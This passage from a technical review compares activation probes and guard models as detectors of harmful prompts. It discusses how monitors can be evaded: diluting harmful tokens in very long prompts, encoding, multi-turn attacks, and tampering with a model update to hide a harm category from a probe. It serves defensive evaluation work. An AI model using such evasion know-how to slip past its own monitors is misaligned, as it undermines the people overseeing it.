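An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose a prompt has 100 harmful tokens that score 4, the harmless tokens score −2, and each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Together, the harmful tokens have as much weight as 100,000 harmless ones. If the prompt has 900 harmless tokens, the harmful ones have 99% of the total weight and the average score is 3.9. If it has 900,000, they have only 10% and the average is −1.4. The probe would catch the request in the short prompt but miss it in the long one.

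In these results, the attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most attacks, although Kramár and colleagues say in one passage that attention probes flag too often in long contexts.

Taking the highest-scoring token for each head avoids the dilution, but with a million tokens there are many chances for one to score high by accident. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time, which largely avoids both problems.

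Text classifiers can also miss more attacks when prompts are long. Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks but more than half of the long ones. The study didn't include a fine-tuned guard. Its long prompts also contained plainly harmful requests, so the results show the effect of length but not of a new jailbreak technique.

### Templates, system prompts and tools

Changing the system prompt or other text before a user's message changes the model's activations, so a probe's score can change even if the model's weights stay the same. A guard model that receives only the user's message is unaffected.

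Two of the updates that Shire and Kim tested also changed the default system prompt. The Llama update added one, and the probe then flagged XSTest's harmless prompts about five times as often. The Qwen update reworded its default prompt, and the probe then flagged them about 2.4 times as often. Shire and Kim didn't test the prompt changes separately, so the new weights may have caused some or all of these increases.

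The chat template matters most to probes that read its markers. In the same Llama update, the false alarm rate more than doubled for a probe that averaged over the user's message, but fell by at least half for one that read the last position in the template. The second probe also used newly chosen settings, so the position may not be the only cause of the difference.

Probes also need separate tests on tool output, since Fomin's probes detected nearly all the attacks hidden there on one model and none on another.

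### What a developer must redo at each release

The amount of work depends on whether the developer has updated the same model or replaced it:

| Detector | After quantization | After fine-tuning | After switching to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Check both error rates | Reset the threshold and retest; realign or retrain if detection has fallen | Choose the layers again, train a new probe and set its threshold |
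| Shared-layer classifier | Check both error rates | Reset the threshold and retest; retrain the added layers if needed | Train new added layers and set the threshold |
| Guard model | Sample the new answers | Retest on the new answers | Retest on the new answers and on disguises the new model can read |

The update studies tested only probes, so the advice for shared-layer classifiers is inferred from their design. Like probes, their added layers depend on the activations of one particular model. An adapter inside the model also depends on the weights it adjusts, which the update may have changed.

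To retrain a probe, the developer can reuse the labelled conversations but not the saved activations, which came from the old model. If the probe also checks answers, its training data should include some answers from the new model.

Checking only the false alarm rate isn't enough. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who could tamper with an update and tried to hide one of three harm categories from the probe. For one category, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without setting off checks on the overall AUROC or the estimated false alarm rate. Testing the probe on a separate set of harmful prompts from each category exposed all three of these attempts. The attacker hadn't tried to evade that test, so the developer would need to keep the prompts secret.

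A guard's threshold may need to change too. If a guard scores every token and stops an answer at the first high score, a model that writes longer answers gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

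## What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair comparison would train a probe and a guard model on the same examples, give them the same text to judge and set them to the same false alarm rate. It would test both on attack families that neither has seen, then let red-teamers attack each one separately. None of the main published comparisons does all of this.

### What to measure

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey "guardrails", their term for systems that check a model's inputs, outputs or internal computation. They classify each guardrail along six dimensions:

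- when it acts (before, during or after the model's computation)
- whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical classifier or a language model
- whether it judges tokens, whole texts or whole conversations
- whether it alters the prompt
- whether it needs access to the protected model's internals
- whether it explains its verdicts

A comparison should report all six, because a difference in any of them could explain the result. For example, WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench when it saw only the prompt, but under 5% when it also saw the answer.

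In their survey, Wang, Ji and colleagues tested 13 versions of existing guardrails on nine kinds of attack. They measured security by the attack success rate and the share of attacks that got past the guardrail. They also measured the false alarm rate and the added delay and memory use. The results can't settle whether probes or guard models are better, because the survey tested no activation probes and didn't compare guardrails at the same false alarm rate.

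A fair comparison should report each measure separately, because a single combined score can mislead. Wang, Ji and colleagues rescaled five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Meta's Prompt Guard came first because it was fast and small and raised few false alarms, even though it let through an average of 60% of attacks. GuardReasoner, checking prompts only, came last despite having the lowest attack success rate. An operator worried about weapons might well prefer GuardReasoner.

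### Match the training and the text

Both detectors should be trained on the same data. Otherwise, the test may measure differences in the data instead of the design, as it probably did when Fomin compared a probe with Llama Guard. The training labels should match too, because probabilities from another guard model carry more information than plain labels.

Researchers should also name the protected model and the guard's base model and give their sizes. Ideally, they would train two guards, one from the protected model and one from a smaller model that an operator could afford to run on all traffic. Comparing the probe with the first guard would show what reading the activations adds when the underlying model is the same.

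Both detectors should see the same text, whether the prompt or the whole exchange. Instructions also affect the comparison, because a guard's input usually includes an instruction to classify the text, while a probe usually reads activations from a model that is preparing to answer. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a 29-token instruction after the user's message to label the input "malicious" or "benign", and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the probe's average AUROC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well on Llama and Gemma. A comparison without such an instruction may therefore understate what a probe can do.

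### Match the false alarms on real traffic

The harmless prompts used to set the thresholds should come from the service that the detectors will protect. Public conversations, such as those in WildChat, are an imperfect substitute. Cunningham and colleagues set their separate input and output guards to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and set their first exchange classifier to the same rate. On production traffic, the separate guards refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Equal rates on WildChat therefore don't guarantee equal rates in use, although the two systems protected different models and their traffic may have differed too.

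A second set of harmless prompts should resemble the attacks, such as science questions for a weapons detector or innocent role-play for a jailbreak detector. Researchers should report false alarms on this set separately, since a probe and a guard that flag ordinary traffic equally often can have very different false alarm rates on it.

Researchers should also measure each detector's false alarm rate on prompts they didn't use to set its threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, set the same 5% limit on false alarms for two monitors. On 762 new requests, the false alarm rate was 3.3% for a monitor that used only observable information and 1.8% for one that used activations. The activation monitor also caught more (70.7% against 62.3%), and its lead would have been larger at equal false alarm rates.

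Very low false alarm rates take many prompts to measure. If a detector's true rate is p, the probability that it flags none of n independent harmless prompts is

(1 − p)^n

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of raising no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts. A detector that passes this test without a false alarm can therefore be said, with 95% confidence, only to have a rate below about 0.1%. On a service with a million harmless queries a day, that could still mean 1,000 false alarms. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n harmless prompts with no false alarms is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 such prompts.

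Matching two detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.1% takes even more benign prompts. Three false alarms in 3,000 prompts is a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Two detectors with that same result could have true rates that differ several-fold. With 100 false alarms in 100,000 prompts, the interval narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

### Hold out whole families and check that the attacks work

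To test how the detectors handle a new technique, researchers have to remove it and its close relatives from both detectors' training data. They can rarely do this with a guard that someone else trained, because its developer may not have published the data. They would need to fine-tune a guard themselves, once for each family of techniques they leave out, and publish their list of families so that others can judge how new each one was to the detectors. The test should also include harmless requests written with the same technique, so that a detector can't score well by flagging everything that uses it.

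Exact copies of a prompt can also end up in both training and test data. Fomin found that about a tenth of the prompts in the benchmark, all of them harmless, appeared in more than one dataset. A detector trained on such prompts may raise fewer false alarms in the test than in use.

Strictly separating training and test data can leave few attacks to test. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, removed duplicates and kept nine whole datasets out of training. This left 10,327 harmless prompts but only 376 malicious ones for testing. With 376 attacks, a measured detection rate of 90% could be off by three points in either direction, even if the attacks were all independent.

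Researchers should also run each attack on the protected model with no detector in place and grade the answers against a list of expected details, as Sharma and colleagues did.

In one of the survey's tests, Wang, Ji and colleagues gave 315 harmful prompts in Bengali to Llama 3 8B. Prompt Guard let all of them through, but only 4.4% produced harmful content, the same share as with no guard. Reporting only the attack success rate would make Prompt Guard look effective, while reporting only the miss rate would make all 315 misses look dangerous. A fair comparison would report the miss rate among the attacks that work, which here is 100% of about 14.

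### Why a thousand prompts are not a thousand tests

Prompts from one attack family tend to succeed or fail together. If a detector can't decode Base64, it will probably miss nearly all of a thousand Base64 prompts, so testing it on all of them reveals little more than testing it on one.

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 100 attacks from each of ten families, and it catches the following shares:

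99%, 98%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 90%, 82%, 70%, 50%, 26%

The average is 80%. An operator wants to know how the detector will do on other families, and the researcher has sampled only ten. If each family's rate is treated as one observation, the standard deviation is 24.5 points and the standard error is 24.5/√10, or 7.7 points. With ten observations, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors, or 17.5 points, to each side, so it runs from about 62% to 98%. If the 1,000 results were independent, the interval would be only 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. Both intervals are for the average across families, but an attacker can choose the family that the detector handles worst.

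A standard formula gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of prompts, m is the number from each family, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same family. In the example ρ is about 0.37. Keeping that value, the formula shows what different test sets would be worth:

| Test set | Total prompts | Effective number |
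|---|---|---|
| 1 family, 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 families, 10 prompts each | 100 | 23 |
| 10 families, 100 prompts each | 1,000 | 27 |
| 100 families, 10 prompts each | 1,000 | 231 |

Adding families therefore helps far more than adding prompts.

The same problem affects Fomin's reported 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC on unseen datasets, which treats all 105,034 prompts as independent. Six of the datasets contain only attacks, 23,120 in total, and the probe's detection rate on them ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. If these prompts were independent, the overall detection rate would have a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points. Counting each dataset as one observation instead gives an average of 73%, plus or minus 22 points.

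Researchers comparing two detectors should count the jailbreak families on which each one wins. If each detector had an even, independent chance of winning each family, one of them would win at least eight of ten families about 11% of the time, and at least nine about 2% of the time. A detector therefore needs at least nine wins out of ten before this count alone is good evidence that it is better.

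David and Fomin faced a similar limit. They had nine datasets with malicious prompts, so the lowest p-value their main test could give was 0.004, however many prompts each dataset contained. They relied instead on a count across three models, in which adding the instruction helped in 22 of 27 model-dataset pairs. But those pairs reuse the same nine datasets, so they aren't 27 independent tests.

A fair comparison would also report a separate result for each dataset, because an average can hide large changes. Telling the Llama model only to read the message carefully hardly changed the probe's average AUROC, but it raised the score on two datasets and lowered it from 83 to 63 points on a third.

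### Why AUROC can hide failure

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including those no operator would use. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts score above every attack, and the other 98% score below every attack. A random attack then outscores a random harmless prompt 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks.

Suppose another detector scores 90% of attacks above every harmless prompt but can't distinguish the rest from harmless text. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95, but it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms.

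Real detectors show a milder form of the same gap. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor that combined activations with observable information had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught 64.2% of target cases, short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which studies how typing errors affect probes, reports that a probe caught 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, even on text without added errors. Reading the activations after a short added suffix raised this to 47.2%.

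A fair comparison would report detection rates for each attack family at fixed false alarm rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. Many public attack collections contain no harmless prompts, so they can't be used alone to measure false alarms. David and Fomin solve this by comparing every collection with the same pool of harmless prompts. Researchers who want a single number can use the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, as Anthropic's 2025 study did, but should still publish the separate rates.

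### Keep the test set out of the design

A researcher who tries many versions of a detector and reports the one that did best on the test set will overstate its performance. The choice of layer and token alone can make a large difference. Across seven such choices on one Llama model, the average accuracy of Fomin's probe on unseen datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%.

Researchers should make design choices and set the threshold on a validation set separate from the test set. If both sets contain the same attack families, the design has been tuned on those families and they no longer count as novel, even if no prompt appears in both. Kramár and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing their validation and test prompts from different distributions. Researchers should also try the same number of versions of each detector, because comparing the best of 100 probes with the only guard model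 trained would favour the probe.

The comparison also needs a classifier that only counts words, trained on the same examples. If it does as well as the probe and the guard model, the test doesn't require either of them to recognize harm. A stronger safeguard is to design the test so that surface features can't predict the answer, as Sadhu and colleagues did by crossing two rules with two scenarios.

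### Attack each detector with equal effort

Researchers would test the detectors against attackers who adapt by randomly assigning red-teamers to attack the same model protected by the probe alone, the guard model alone, or both. Each group would get the same questions, rewards and time, and the same feedback when a detector blocks an attack. Automated attackers would get the same number of queries.

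A fair comparison runs each automated attack several times, because the results vary. The *SoK* survey includes X-Teaming, in which language models plan and revise an attack over several messages. X-Teaming succeeded on 91% of 100 requests to an unprotected Llama 3 8B, and on 97% when a guardrail called SelfDefend checked the prompts. A system that only blocks prompts shouldn't help an attacker, so the six-point difference is probably due to chance.

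Human red-teaming can reveal large differences but probably not small ones. Suppose one system has five serious vulnerabilities per million queries and another has ten. Researchers would need nearly five million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Anthropic's four campaigns had about 1.7 million queries in total. Researchers could learn more from the same effort by also counting attacks that get the model to answer a single question, which are more common than attacks that work on most questions.

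### How the published comparisons score

The table covers the steps on which the studies differ most. Sadhu and colleagues also include a word-count baseline. None of these studies had people put equal effort into attacking the probe alone, the guard alone, and both together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a probe and a guard separately, but only with automated searches.

| Study | Same training data? | Same false alarm rate? | New attacks held out? | Attacks confirmed to work? | No tuning on test attacks? |
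|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes, over a range | Some disguises | Red-team attacks, on other models | Unclear |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Same source, different labels | Yes, on WildChat | New red-teamers, not families | Yes, but perhaps on other models | No |
| Kramár and colleagues | No, prompted classifiers | Only roughly, in an appendix | Yes, for the probe | Narratives only | Mostly |
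| He and colleagues | Apparently, with the same base model | Yes, over a range | Human attacks, not families | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Fomin | No | Yes, in an appendix | Datasets, for the probe only | No | Yes, on the main model |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Xuan and colleagues (trained head) | Yes | No, F1 only | Datasets, not families | No | Unclear |
| Sadhu and colleagues | No | No, mainly AUROC | Datasets, for the probe only | No | Yes |
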